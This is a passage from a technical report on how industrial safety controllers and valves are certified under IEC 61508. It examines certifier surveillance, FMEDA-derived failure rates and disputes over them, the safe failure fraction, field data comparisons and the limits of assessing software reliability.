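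The inspectors list 41 main documents, including five specifications for the output module's architecture, hardware and software requirements, and hardware and software designs. All five are dated after the September visit, when the inspectors witnessed tests on that module. The software design specification is dated 26 October, five days before the certificate. In the development process that the inspectors approved, requirements come before design, and design before testing. The engineers may have worked from drafts and issued the final versions later, which is common, but the report contains no explanation for the dates.

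The report also lists the output module's firmware as build 92 on one page and build 90 on another. This may be only a typing error, but an approval applies to particular versions, and a plant engineer could not tell from the report alone which build the inspectors had approved.

They concluded that both modules are suitable for functions up to SIL 3 and that the Tricon as a whole remains so. TÜV Rheinland states that the test results apply exclusively to the samples tested. A certificate from TÜV NORD (2024) for the car-parts supplier HELLA similarly rules out any general conclusion about series production. Testing a sample can reveal a design error but not a later manufacturing fault, such as one caused by a bad batch of capacitors.

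### Surveillance after the certificate

Surveillance deals with what happens to the product after the assessors have left. Manufacturers change almost all products, exida notes, because parts become obsolete or because they find ways to save money. How often the certifier returns varies considerably, even within one company. The current rules of TÜV Rheinland distinguish four cases:

| Certificate | Validity | Regular checks |
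|---|---|---|
| Product, without the TÜV Rheinland conformity mark | At most 5 years | None; the company responds to complaints |
| Product, with the mark | No time limit | At least once per calendar year |
| Safety management process | 3 years | At least every 12 months |
| Individual plant or application | No time limit | None |

TÜV Rheinland may also make spot checks at its discretion. A manufacturer that wants the mark pays an annual licence fee, which covers the regular monitoring. Inspectors may therefore check one controller with a TÜV Rheinland certificate every year and not check a similar certified controller again for five years.

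BSI visits holders of its functional safety mark every year. TÜV NORD audits the safety management of the German electronics manufacturer Weidmüller every year and recertifies the company every five years, according to PresseBox's *Weidmüller receives the Functional Safety Management Certificate from TÜV NORD*. exida periodically reassesses products and publishes a surveillance date, which it says lets potential customers see if a manufacturer has stopped having its product checked.

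exida's review of the DeltaV SIS is an example of such an audit. Fisher-Rosemount ordered it in October 2017, about four years after the previous one, and exida issued the report on 8 January 2018. The assessors worked remotely. Medoff and Yozallinas list eight things they looked at: changes to procedures, changes to the product, the manufacturer's analyses of those changes, shipments and returned units, the safety manual, the FMEDA, the use of the certificate in advertising, and recommendations from the previous audit.

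Medoff and Yozallinas found nothing that threatened the certificate. The manufacturer had made no safety-related design changes, and the failures among returned units were consistent with the rates the FMEDA had predicted. But the documents they received included a change to the watchdog timer, a circuit that normally acts when a processor stops responding and would usually count as part of the protection. The manufacturer had analysed and tested the change, and there may be a good reason for classing it as unrelated to safety, but they do not give one in the public report.

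A remote audit can examine records quite well, but it is a poor way to check whether the factory still builds the product as they describe.

### Changes and lists of approved revisions

Certifiers also differ over who may approve a change between audits. A TÜV Rheinland certificate covers only products that match the evaluated sample, and it automatically becomes invalid if the product changes. Read literally, this rule applies even to a new type of resistor. The manufacturer must report changes immediately and order a new evaluation if it wants to keep the modified product certified.

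exida left more to the manufacturer of the DeltaV SIS. Medoff and Yozallinas explain that a competent person or team, approved by exida, could judge and release modifications. Emerson's own functional safety management team had this role. Before each renewal, the manufacturer had to submit lists of all reported anomalies and completed modifications, together with its analysis of their effects on safety and its plans for retesting. exida then reviewed the team's decisions.

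This arrangement lets a manufacturer correct a fault without waiting for an outside assessor. But if the team wrongly classes a change as harmless, the modified product may be on sale for years before exida looks at it. Even then, exida could miss the mistake, because its review covered only a subset of the changes.

Users need to know which revisions a certificate covers. For the Tricon, TÜV Rheinland and Triconex jointly released a list of valid hardware modules and firmware versions, and the test report refers users to the current edition. The list can change without a new certificate, so a plant engineer has to compare the current edition with the installed modules.

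Exact lists of versions are more useful than open-ended descriptions. In the product description for the DeltaV SIS, Medoff and Yozallinas give the software version as "3.2.0.8 or higher", which includes future versions that cannot yet be assessed. They therefore also list the hardware revisions current in January 2018 and refer users to the manufacturer for later ones.

Rockwell Automation's *Firmware Upgrade Guidelines for Safety Controllers* states that all the company's major and minor firmware releases for safety controllers are certified for safety use, but users must still analyse how an upgrade affects their own plant. They first read the release notes for every version between the old firmware and the new, looking for changes to safety functions, and check that the new firmware is compatible with their hardware. They then assess the hazards of any relevant change and decide what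 to test again.

Users who upgrade also have to delete and regenerate the safety signature, a code that identifies the exact safety program in the controller. An upgrade can change the compiler, which translates the user's program into processor instructions. The same program may then produce different instructions, so Rockwell Automation tells users to check that it still compiles correctly.

### Expiry, suspension and withdrawal

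A time-limited certificate becomes invalid automatically when its period ends. Before then, the manufacturer can ask for a new assessment of the product as it is currently made. TÜV Rheinland applies the requirements in force at that time, so a controller that met an older edition of a standard may need changes or new evidence. A manufacturer about to discontinue the product may let the certificate lapse.

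A certifier can also act on problems in the field if it hears of them. The holder of a TÜV Rheinland certificate must record complaints, safety-related failures and damage involving the product, and hand over these records if the certifier asks. The manufacturer must report design changes at once, without being asked. A certifier that does not ask about failures may therefore learn of them late, particularly if the product is not checked yearly.

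TÜV Rheinland may restrict, suspend or withdraw a certificate if it finds that the product does not meet the requirements, or if the manufacturer refuses monitoring or fails to correct a deviation in time. Other grounds include misleading advertising, unpaid fees, bankruptcy and a change in the underlying standard. The manufacturer normally has two weeks to respond before the decision, but TÜV Rheinland can skip this step in urgent cases. Intertek withdraws its certificate and mark if a manufacturer makes an unauthorised design change that affects the product's SIL or general safety.

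TÜV Rheinland marks withdrawn and invalid certificates in its public database, but keeps the reasons in its own archive and shares them with the certificate holder. A plant owner who finds a controller's certificate marked as withdrawn cannot tell from the entry whether the product has a dangerous defect or the manufacturer has not paid a bill.

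## Where the failure rates on certificates come from

Plant designers take each device's dangerous undetected failure rate from its certificate, or from the report behind it, and use it to calculate PFDavg. The rate is seldom measured directly. A thousand safety PLCs with a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour would produce about one such failure in eleven years, and exida's *Combining Field Failure Data with New Instrument Design Margins* (2014) points out that products often become obsolete before enough have failed. Analysts therefore predict the rate from data on the device's parts, or infer it from returned units or laboratory tests. Two certification bodies arrived at figures for the same solenoid valve that differ by a factor of about 400.

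### Adding up the parts

The usual way to predict the failure rate of an electronic device is an FMEDA (failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis). William Goble, who later co-founded exida, first published the technique in 1992. For each part in the device, the analyst does the following:

1. Look up the part's failure rate in a component database.
2. Divide that rate among the ways the part can fail, such as a short circuit or an open circuit.
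3. Decide what each of these failures does to the safety function.
4. Estimate the diagnostic coverage, which is the share of the dangerous failures that the device's own diagnostics catch.

The analyst then adds up the results. The usual unit is the FIT, one failure per billion hours.

The table below applies the method to a simplified output stage of a safety PLC. The stage holds a shut-off valve open by feeding current to the valve's solenoid. The optocoupler transmits the switching signal as light. All the rates are illustrative.

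| Part and failure | Rate (FIT) | Effect | Coverage | Safe | Dangerous detected | Dangerous undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor, short circuit | 10 | Current cannot stop | 90% | | 9 | 1 |
| Transistor, open circuit | 10 | Valve closes | | 10 | | |
| Optocoupler, stuck on | 10 | Current cannot stop | 90% | | 9 | 1 |
| Optocoupler, stuck off | 20 | Valve closes | | 20 | | |
| Resistor, open circuit | 4 | Transistor may stay on | 0% | | | 4 |
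| Resistor, value drifts | 6 | None | | | | |
| Total | 60 | | | 30 | 18 | 6 |

The resistor accounts for a sixth of all failures but two thirds of the dangerous undetected ones, because no self-test covers it. An engineer improving this circuit would start with the resistor.

In a real analysis the list of parts is much longer, but the summary looks similar. In an exida report for the German electronics manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, Aschenbrenner (2012) lists 259 FIT of safe failures, 9 FIT of dangerous detected failures and 26 FIT of dangerous undetected failures for one device. With a yearly proof test, the device's PFDavg is 0.000113.

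Classifying failures as safe or dangerous takes judgement and depends on how the customer uses the device. In *IEC 61508 Product Approvals*, the safety engineer Angela Summers gives the example of a burnt-out solenoid coil. The failure is safe if the plant trips by cutting the current and dangerous if it trips by switching the current on. Summers therefore wants manufacturers to publish the whole list of failure modes, so that users can classify the failures for their own plants. Most of the reports she reviewed contained only the totals.

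Assumptions about testing can matter even more. Aschenbrenner (2014) gives a small pilot solenoid valve from the manufacturer GEMÜ a dangerous undetected failure rate of 39.4 FIT. It gives the same valve a rate of 0.4 FIT if users fully stroke it and check it for leaks at least ten times as often as they expect to need it. A designer who uses the lower figure without arranging these tests underestimates the rate by a factor of about 100.

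### Safe failure fraction and redundancy

An analyst calculates a device's safe failure fraction (SFF) from the three totals in its FMEDA:

SFF = (safe + dangerous detected) / (safe + dangerous detected + dangerous undetected)

For the output stage above, this is 48/54, or 89 per cent.

According to Summers, the IEC 61508 committee introduced the SFF to stop manufacturers from claiming a high SIL for a single device just because its predicted failure rate was low. A device with a low SFF needs redundancy, whatever its PFDavg. IEC 61508 calls this procedure Route 1H. It classes simple devices with well-understood failure modes, such as most valves, as type A, and complex ones, such as anything with a microprocessor, as type B. The table shows the highest SIL a designer may claim.

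| SFF | Type A, single | Type A, two redundant | Type B, single | Type B, two redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | Not allowed | SIL 1 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 99% and above | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

Crossing an SFF boundary can save a lot of money. According to the refining magazine PTQ (2024), a SIL 3 function needs three valves in series if their SFF is below 60 per cent, but only two if it is 60 per cent or more. Manufacturers have therefore always tried to show an SFF of at least 60 per cent.

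The SFF has two weaknesses as a safeguard. Analysts calculate it from the same predicted failure rates that it is supposed to guard against, so an optimistic prediction can distort both the rates and the SFF. It is also a ratio, so doubling a device's safe and detected failures raises it as much as halving the dangerous undetected ones. Summers complains that a device that fails often but has extensive diagnostics is easier to certify for SIL 3 than one that rarely fails and has none. Aschenbrenner's device for Pepperl+Fuchs has an SFF of 91 per cent, just enough for a single type B device in a SIL 2 function, although its diagnostics catch only 20 of its 294 FIT. The analyst classed nearly all the rest as safe.

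The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 added Route 2H, an alternative that does not use the SFF. exida's *Back to the Basics 19 Route 2H* quotes the conditions for using this route. The failure rates must come from field data on equipment in a similar application and environment, collected according to a published standard, and the analyst must estimate their uncertainty, for example as a 90 per cent confidence interval. Route 2H has simpler redundancy rules than the SFF route. For functions needed no more than once a year, a single device may serve up to SIL 2, and SIL 3 requires two.

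exida applies these conditions to parts as well as whole products. exida's *Welcome to the 2H Initiative* states that the company uses Route 2H for any device whose components have together accumulated over a billion hours of field data. A newly designed valve can therefore qualify through springs and seals that have worked for years in other valves. This is a generous reading of "equipment in use", since a new combination of old parts can fail in new ways.

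Designers in the process industry now depend on the published rates more than they used to. *SIS Design with Credible Failure Rates* (2023), a conference paper, explains that the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 required minimum redundancy because good failure rates did not exist. The 2016 edition relaxed this requirement on the assumption that they had become available. With a low enough rate, a designer can now calculate a high SIL for a design with fewer devices and a proof test only every four years.

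### The globe valve and the 2010 edition

Summers, writing in 2008, found many reports in which analysts had raised the SFF by counting "no effect" failures as safe. These are defects, such as the drifting resistor in the table above, that leave the device working. Under the standard's own definition, a failure ends a device's ability to do its job, so Summers objected that they were not failures at all. In the worked example, the manufacturer of a globe valve claimed 0.008226 real failures a year and 0.009356 "no effect" failures. The other figures in this table follow from those two and the SFFs that Summers gives:

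| | Without "no effect" failures | With "no effect" failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per year, all kinds | 0.0082 | 0.0176 |
| Dangerous undetected failures per year | 0.0034 | 0.0034 |
| SFF | 59.2% | 80.9% |
| Highest SIL for a single valve | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| PFDavg with a yearly proof test | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |

The valve is no safer with the figures in the right-hand column, but they allow a plant to use it alone in a SIL 2 function. The figure without "no effect" failures was only just below 60 per cent, so the manufacturer could have reached 60 per cent by counting less than 2 per cent of the "no effect" failures it claimed.

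Summers expected little improvement from the next edition of IEC 61508, but the committee did act on this point. Under the rules in force since 2010, as described in Analog Devices' *Safe vs Dangerous*, a failure counts as safe only if it sends the system to a safe state or makes that more likely. Analysts have to classify "no effect" failures and "no part" failures (those of components that play no role in the safety function) separately from safe failures, and leave both out of the SFF. exida says the committee made the change because companies had been "cheating" by adding extra parts and "no effect" failures to the calculation.

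An exida report on an output module from the German manufacturer R. Stahl shows how much difference this can make. Aschenbrenner (2011), working to the new edition, lists 146 FIT of safe failures, 30 FIT of dangerous detected failures and 176 FIT of dangerous undetected failures, and leaves out 443 FIT of "no effect" failures. These figures give an SFF of 50 per cent, but it would have been 78 per cent if the "no effect" failures had been counted as safe. Aschenbrenner does not state an SFF for the module, because the rule applies to the complete final element that the module drives.

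The new definitions can still be interpreted in different ways. Analog Devices describes a chip that fails dangerously if its ground pin loses contact. The designer adds a second ground pin, so that both must lose contact before the chip fails. But the standard also counts a failure as dangerous if it only makes correct operation less likely. Under a literal reading, the loss of either pin is dangerous, so the dangerous failure rate doubles and the SFF falls, although the chip is now safer. Another analyst could reasonably class the loss of one pin as "no effect". Two competent people can therefore calculate different SFFs for the same circuit, though probably not as different as 59 and 81 per cent.

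### Databases, returns and cycle tests

An FMEDA is only as accurate as its data on parts, and the failure rates on some certificates come from other methods. The three common sources of data are component databases, warranty returns and cycle tests, and each is biased in a different way.

Component databases, such as the Siemens standard SN 29500 that Pepperl+Fuchs has used, list failure rates for standard parts. They work well for electronics because the same types of resistor and transistor appear in thousands of products and engineers know a lot about them. However, an FMEDA normally describes a device that is installed correctly and works in the conditions its designers intended. Harvey Dearden, an engineer at the British firm Time Domain Solutions, lists some of what this leaves out: people stand on equipment, liquids drip on it, scaffolding hits it and lightning sends voltage spikes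 through it. The predicted rate is therefore likely to be too low for devices out on the plant and more accurate for a safety PLC in a locked, air-conditioned room.

Warranty returns are real failures, but the failure rates calculated from them are even more optimistic. Manufacturers do not know what share of failed units customers send back, or how many hours the unreturned units have run. exida adds that manufacturers exclude many returned units as "no problem found" or "customer abuse". If ten valves in a large batch fail, customers return four, and the manufacturer accepts two of those as genuine failures, the calculated rate is a fifth of the true one. It is lower still if the manufacturer counts time in storage as time in service. Dangerous undetected failures are particularly likely to be missing, since users often discover them only at a proof test, when the warranty may have run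 out.

In a cycle test, a laboratory opens and closes a set of valves until some of them fail. The result is usually a B10D value, the number of cycles after which 10 per cent of the units have failed dangerously. If the valve will make n movements a year, analysts estimate the dangerous failure rate per hour as follows:

λD ≈ 0.1 × n / (B10D × 8,760)

This is reasonable for a robot that moves all day, because its parts wear out. A shut-off valve in a chemical plant may stand still for a year while its seals harden and its metal corrodes. Schumacher and Isenberg, in *Is the mode of operation a meaningful measure for mechanical components*, suggest that ageing dominates if a component moves less than once a year, and that wear dominates if it moves more than once a day. A laboratory that completes a hundred thousand cycles in a few weeks learns almost nothing about ageing.

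### One solenoid valve, two certificates

In *Assumed 10 Demands Per Year*, Goble describes what can happen when a designer uses the result of such a test for a valve that rarely moves. During a review of a plant's calculations, an engineer presented a 2009 TÜV Rheinland certificate that gave a solenoid valve a dangerous failure rate of 4.57 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. exida's certificate for the same valve gives 1.88 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

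| | TÜV Rheinland | exida |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures per hour | 4.57 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.88 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Average time between dangerous failures | 250,000 years | 610 years |
| PFDavg with a yearly proof test, if diagnostics catch none of them | 0.000002 | 0.00082 |

Goble noticed an assumed demand rate of ten a year on the TÜV Rheinland certificate. Goble writes that companies in the process industry would redesign a process that needed its safety function that often. Goble's "best guess" is that the figure came from cycle tests.

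The arithmetic supports this guess, because the rates on two certificates convert to round B10D values, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. With ten movements a year, the formula above converts 4.57 × 10⁻¹⁰ to a B10D of almost exactly 250,000 cycles. exida's *Getting Realistic Failure Rate Data Part 5* discusses a second solenoid certificate with the same assumption and a rate of 9.13 × 10⁻¹⁰, which converts to 125,000 cycles.

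The mistake is to apply a formula for wear to a device that mostly ages, whatever number of demands the analyst assumes. In the cycle formula, fewer movements mean fewer failures, so assuming one demand a year would have given a rate ten times lower still, and a valve that never moved would never fail. Goble says that frequent cycling prevents sticking and cold welding, the bonding of metal surfaces that stay pressed together. According to exida, cycle-test results should not be used for devices that stand still for more than 100 to 200 hours at a time, and at ten demands a year the average gap is 876 hours.

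exida's higher figure has some support from the field. The average total failure rate in its analyses of four solenoid valves was about 20 per cent above the rate that Dow, the American chemical company, found in its own plants.

Goble warns that a design with the lower figure "might be 400 times unsafe", but that is true only of the solenoid valve, not of a whole safety function. The earlier example calculation for the gas vessel left out the solenoid valve and gave a PFDavg of about 0.0027. Adding the valve with exida's figure raises the total to about 0.0035, which still meets the vessel's target of 0.005. The error would matter much more in a SIL 3 function, where the valve alone would use up four fifths of the permitted 0.001.

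### exida against TÜV Italia

exida has also quarrelled in public with TÜV Italia, the Italian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD. An engineer at an operating company had compared certificates for two similar products and found exida's failure rates about ten times higher. exida replied that the difference probably lay in the definition of a random failure. A TÜV engineer had once said that most failures of mechanical devices were systematic and so did not count, and another TÜV report had counted only manufacturing defects. exida says it counts every kind of product failure. It also says that it arranged nearly a dozen meetings with competitors to reconcile their methods, and that TÜV Italia's analyst refused to explain his. This is exida's account of the talks, and TÜV Italia may remember them differently.

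TÜV Italia still issues certificates with very low failure rates. Its *Compliance with IEC EN 61508* (2024) covers hydraulic solenoid valves from the Italian manufacturer Atos, with dangerous undetected rates from about 0.3 to 14 FIT. The certificates name Route 2H, so the rates should come from field experience. One group of valves has a total failure rate of 3.9 FIT. To show with 90 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher, Atos would need about 590 million operating hours without a failure, or 67,000 valves running for a year. A large manufacturer may well have sold that many, but it would also have to know that none had failed, and customers do not report every failure. TÜV Italia leaves the evidence to a separate report.

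exida is hardly a neutral party. Besides competing with the TÜVs for certification work, it sells a component database, an FMEDA tool for manufacturers, and software in which plant designers calculate their SILs with exida's failure rates. Every engineer who concludes that other certifiers' figures are unrealistic is a potential customer. exida's own reports are not clear of Summers's criticism either. Summers names no analysts, but "no effect" and "annunciation undetected", two of the categories that Summers attacks, are standard terms in exida's FMEDAs.

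exida also argues that a higher failure rate leads to a safer design. This is usually true, since the designer has to add redundancy or testing, but it would justify any exaggeration. Extra testing can do harm as well. Schumacher and Isenberg report that plants have "tested to death" some valves by moving them too often. Whether exida's rates are right is a question for field data.

### Certificate figures against field data

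Summers cites a 2007 guideline from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body. The guideline compared pressure transmitters from various manufacturers and found that the theoretical time between dangerous failures was three to ten times longer than plant owners' experience suggested. Summers does not say how many transmitters the comparison covered.

In 2012, Dearden made a broader comparison between typical values from field databases and those from certificates. The ratios in the last column are calculated from these values.

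| Device | Years between dangerous failures, field | Years between dangerous failures, certificates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure transmitter | 150 | 1,000 | 6.7 |
| Level transmitter | 115 | 140 | 1.2 |
| Flow transmitter | 225 | 900 | 4.0 |
| Temperature transmitter | 150 | 2,900 | 19 |
| Remotely operated valve | 115 | 200 | 1.7 |
| Solenoid valve | 125 | 200 | 1.6 |

Dearden calls these values "ranging shots" and gives no sample sizes, so the individual ratios deserve little weight. But every certificate value is better than its field value. exida's rate for the solenoid valve, one dangerous failure in about 610 years, is also nearly five times better than Dearden's field value, so if Dearden is right, even the higher of the two disputed figures is optimistic.

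Much better documented data come from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, whose PDS handbook lists failure rates for safety equipment, mainly from oil and gas installations. The latest edition, *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), is based on records that equipment experts and plant staff classified by hand. The records cover 1,846 shutdown valves at ten facilities between 2006 and 2019. In 92 million operating hours, these valves and their actuators had 248 dangerous undetected failures. Ottermo and colleagues gave less weight to two facilities with unusually many failures and arrived at a rate of 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one failure per valve in about 50 years.

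The calculation for the gas vessel used a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the shut-off valve. With the Norwegian rate, the valve alone has a PFDavg of 0.010, and the whole function narrowly misses SIL 2. Its PFDavg is also about twice the vessel's target of 0.005. The plant's owner would need a second valve or more frequent tests.

Failure rates varied widely around the average. Valves of up to 1 inch had 1.3 dangerous undetected failures per million hours, and those over 18 inches had 7.0. The rates at individual facilities ranged from 1.1 to 6.9. A single figure on a certificate cannot be right for all of these valves, even if the certifier worked carefully.

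Other comparisons favour at least one certifier, exida. OREDA, a project in which oil companies pool their reliability data, gives pressure transmitters a total failure rate of 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Dow found 4.96 × 10⁻⁷, and exida's FMEDAs average 5.02 × 10⁻⁷. These figures agree closely, but they cover all failures, including safe ones. exida also left out SINTEF's figure because that figure includes the connections between the transmitter and the process, where plugging tends to occur.

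*Comparison of Valve Failure Rates Estimated from Field Failure Data* (Bukowski, Goble and Harris, 2021) compares exida's predictions for specific valve models with field data from three sites. In all four comparisons, the prediction lay within the 70 per cent confidence interval of the field data. This is weak evidence for the predictions, because the four data sets contain only two failures in total. The gate valve had no failures in about a million hours, and its interval runs from 155 to 1,850 FIT, so a prediction could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction and still fall inside it.

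Bukowski and colleagues also adjusted each prediction for the quality of the site's maintenance and safety culture, which lowered the predicted rate for one relief valve from 226 to 87 FIT. They suggest that engineers could use the difference between predicted and observed rates to measure a site's safety culture, but engineers who did so could no longer use the same data to test the prediction.

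exida reports that field failure rates can differ between sites by a factor of 2 to 20 solely because the sites define "failure" differently. The three- to tenfold gap for pressure transmitters is within that range, so it does not prove that the manufacturers were wrong, but a gap of several hundredfold is far outside it.

Summers and Goble have come to agree on the general point. In March 2023 they joined engineers from Praxair and Bayer on a panel at an American Institute of Chemical Engineers meeting. The abstract, *Summary of the Panel Discussion "Using Credible Failure Rates for SIS Ensures Process Safety"* (Summers, Goble and colleagues, 2023), states that many published failure rates are too low, especially for mechanical final elements such as valves. This was the premise of the discussion rather than a finding from new data. Still, Praxair and Bayer operate plants and do not sell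 failure rates.

### Wear, plugging and corrosion

Defenders of low rates reply that critics count the wrong failures. A manufacturer does not know whether a customer will use its valve in clean nitrogen or in hot crude oil full of sand. If the valve corrodes or clogs, the defenders say, the plant's engineers chose the wrong valve or maintained it badly. Such a failure is systematic, and IEC 61508 requires a failure rate only for random hardware failures. The German guideline VDI/VDE 2180-4 (VDI/VDE, 2021) likewise describes random faults in mechanical components as extremely rare and systematic ones as by far the most important.

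The best evidence for the reply comes from plant operators. In *Random Failures of Mechanical Components in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2022), Schmitt-Pauksztat and Hablawetz, who work for Bayer and BASF, analysed a failure database run by NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industry. It contains 1,392 failures of valve assemblies in 1.47 billion operating hours, or about 1,000 FIT. After they excluded systematic failures, only 72 dangerous undetected failures were left, which puts the rate below 100 FIT. When they also excluded solenoid failures and those caused by ageing and wear, they counted 14 for the valve and actuator and put the rate below 25 FIT. They conclude that designers can neglect random valve failures when they calculate PFDavg.

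These data make some very low certificate figures look less absurd as rates of purely random failures. The 14 failures in 1.47 billion hours amount to about 10 FIT for an actuator and valve together, so the 3.06 FIT on one actuator's certificate, or one dangerous failure in over 37,000 years, is not wildly out of line. Chris O'Brien of exida ridicules that certificate, and its figure is a very poor forecast of how often the actuator will fail to move.

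The plant's owner needs that forecast, because the vessel bursts whether the valve failed from corrosion or a defect. Schmitt-Pauksztat and Hablawetz do not report how many of the excluded failures were dangerous and undetected, so the forecast cannot be calculated from their figures. They say that systematic failures need attention, through better selection, installation and maintenance. This is good advice, but the 248 failures of the Norwegian valves occurred at plants whose experienced operators already knew it.

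Dearden adds that many of these failures behave like random ones. Nobody knows when scaffolding will hit a transmitter, but a proof test reveals the damage afterwards, so the PFDavg formula can handle it. A proof test would probably miss a programming error. Dearden proposes that designers add one dangerous failure per 300 years to the certificate figure of a typical field device. A transmitter certified at one dangerous failure per 750 years would then count as one per 217 years, and even a perfect transmitter could do no better than one per 300 years. Dearden admits that the number has little scientific basis, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that it is zero.

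The size of the gap also tests the reply. According to Dearden, an earlier edition of the SINTEF handbook attributed 30 to 50 per cent of dangerous undetected failures in sensors and final elements to random hardware failure. Leaving out the other failures would lower the rate by a factor of two or three. This could explain Dearden's own ratios for valves and part of the ratio for pressure transmitters, but not a factor of 400. The NAMUR data imply a much smaller random share, but that share depends on how plant staff labelled each failure, and the cause of a stuck valve is seldom obvious.

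CEN's *EN 17955:2024* (2024), a new European standard on automated safety valves, addresses this problem directly. It acknowledges that random and systematic failures in mechanical devices can't always be separated. A manufacturer may exclude a failure as systematic only after identifying and resolving its cause, and must count failures of unknown origin as random. The standard also lists failure rates for common valves and parts, with separate parts lists for devices that move rarely and often. According to Schumacher, who works for TÜV Rheinland, and Isenberg, manufacturers, plant operators and certification bodies all took part in the work. If certifiers adopt the standard, their failure rates for similar valves should differ less. TÜV Italia's certificates for Atos, issued four months after the standard appeared, refer only to IEC 61508.

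## What an assessment can show about software

The PFDavg of a safety function does not include software failures, because only random hardware failures have a failure rate. Part 3 of IEC 61508 instead sets requirements for how the manufacturer develops the program inside a safety PLC.

### Techniques, documents and systematic capability

Tables in Part 3 list techniques for each stage of development and grade them as "recommended" or "highly recommended" at each SIL. According to Ladkin's *Collected stopgap measures* (2018), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, formal methods are highly recommended for SIL 3 and SIL 4. Engineers using these methods specify parts of a program mathematically and prove that it has certain properties. A developer may leave out a highly recommended technique but has to justify the choice to the assessor.

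Ladkin counts almost 60 documents that a manufacturer must produce for its software, about a third of them on testing. A manufacturer that does not plan for these documents from the start will very likely be unable to show compliance. Assessors are also likely to check traceability, which means that each safety requirement is linked to a test and each test to a requirement.

The assessment results in the systematic capability grade on the certificate. The standard defines this grade as a measure of confidence that the product is protected well enough against systematic failures for the corresponding SIL, provided the user follows the safety manual. An SC 3 grade therefore means that the development met the requirements for SIL 3, but it cannot be converted into a number of failures per hour.

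The committee regulated the process because, as *The Use of Formal Methods* explains, engineers cannot yet measure software risk statistically at anything like the level that safety requires. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, cite an estimate that showing a rate below one failure per billion hours would take a billion hours of testing, or 114,155 years. They say that testing before release can generally demonstrate no better than one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. For functions that act continuously, even SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

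### From a good process to a low failure rate

A designer who puts an SC 3 controller in a SIL 3 function relies on its software failing no more often than SIL 3 allows. The reasoning is that the manufacturer used the techniques for SIL 3, that software developed this way contains few dangerous faults, and that few faults cause few failures. The assessor has examined only the manufacturer's use of the techniques, and the rest is inferred.

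Habli and colleagues call this a "large inductive gap". They quote the safety engineer Felix Redmill, who describes the processes assigned to each SIL as value judgements and warns that even following them carefully may not achieve the SIL. They also quote John McDermid, who found that the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter processes produce software with lower failure rates, though he did not consider this assessment conclusive.

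The aviation software standard DO-178B states that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate, and that engineers may not use such a rate in the safety assessment of the aircraft. IEC 61508 is less clear because it uses the same label, SIL 3, for both a set of techniques and a numerical range. Guerra and Hinde argue in *The Role of Certification in the Safety Demonstration of COTS EDDs* that the numerical ranges imply a software failure rate, even though the standard rejects the idea.

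Guerra and Hinde work for Adelard, a British consultancy that assesses commercial instruments containing software for use in nuclear power stations. They point out that IEC 61508 requires at least 70 per cent confidence in hardware failure data but sets no such figure for software. In an experiment they cite, uncertainties led experts who reviewed the evidence for a SIL 2 claim to treat the system as SIL 1.

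### Estimating the remaining faults

One way to narrow the gap is to estimate how many faults a development process leaves behind. Adelard's barrier model does this by treating each review or test as a barrier that stops some of the faults. The analyst needs to know how many faults the developers introduce per 1,000 lines of code and what share of them each barrier catches. The figures below are illustrative and cover only coding faults:

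| Stage | Share of remaining faults found | Faults left per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | | 25 |
| Code review | 60% | 10 |
| Module tests | 80% | 2 |
| Static analysis | 50% | 1 |

Static analysis examines code automatically without running it. A program of 10,000 lines would go on sale with about ten coding faults. The full model counts faults in requirements, design and code separately, since a barrier that catches one kind may miss another. Module tests, for example, are good at finding coding faults but rarely reveal errors in the specification.

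Bloomfield and Guerra (2002), in *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, tried the model on two projects at a company that develops safety-critical systems. Using rates from one project, they predicted a 50 per cent chance that the other had between two and seven remaining faults. Users had found five. This result is encouraging, but it is one comparison, and Bloomfield and Guerra had doubts about the second project's data.

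They also found that the same process can produce very different results each time it is used. In one project that went through the full development cycle twice, requirements reviews found 0.47 faults per 100 lines in the first cycle and 2.00 in the second. The company's design and code reviews caught at most about 30 per cent of the faults present, whereas published figures for comparable work ranged from 40 to 90 per cent. An assessor who confirms only that reviews took place would give effective and ineffective reviews the same credit.

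The assessor also cannot rely on the number of faults that the developers found. In the example above, the developers find 24 of 25 faults per 1,000 lines, leaving one. If every barrier worked a little less well, they might find 22 and leave three. The record would look almost the same, but the product would contain three times as many faults. Bloomfield and Guerra saw this effect when they varied the efficiency of the barriers in their model.

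### From faults to a mean time between failures

The number of faults does not determine the failure rate, because one fault may cause a failure every day and another only once in a thousand years. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, avoid this problem by calculating the worst case.

Suppose a fault causes λ failures per hour, and the manufacturer corrects it as soon as it causes one. The probability that the fault is still there after T hours of operation is e^(−λT), so its expected contribution to the future failure rate is λe^(−λT). If λ is large, the manufacturer has almost certainly found the fault already. If λ is small, the fault hardly matters. The worst value lies in between, at λ = 1/T, where the contribution is 1/(eT). For N faults the total can be no more than N/(eT), which gives a lower bound on the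 mean time between failures (MTBF):

MTBF ≥ eT / N

With ten remaining faults, showing an MTBF of one million hours takes 10 × 1,000,000 / e (where e is about 2.718), or about 3.7 million hours of operation. This is equivalent to running 420 controllers for a year. SIL 3 allows a continuously acting function at most one dangerous failure in ten million hours, so if all ten faults were dangerous, the operation needed would rise to 37 million hours.

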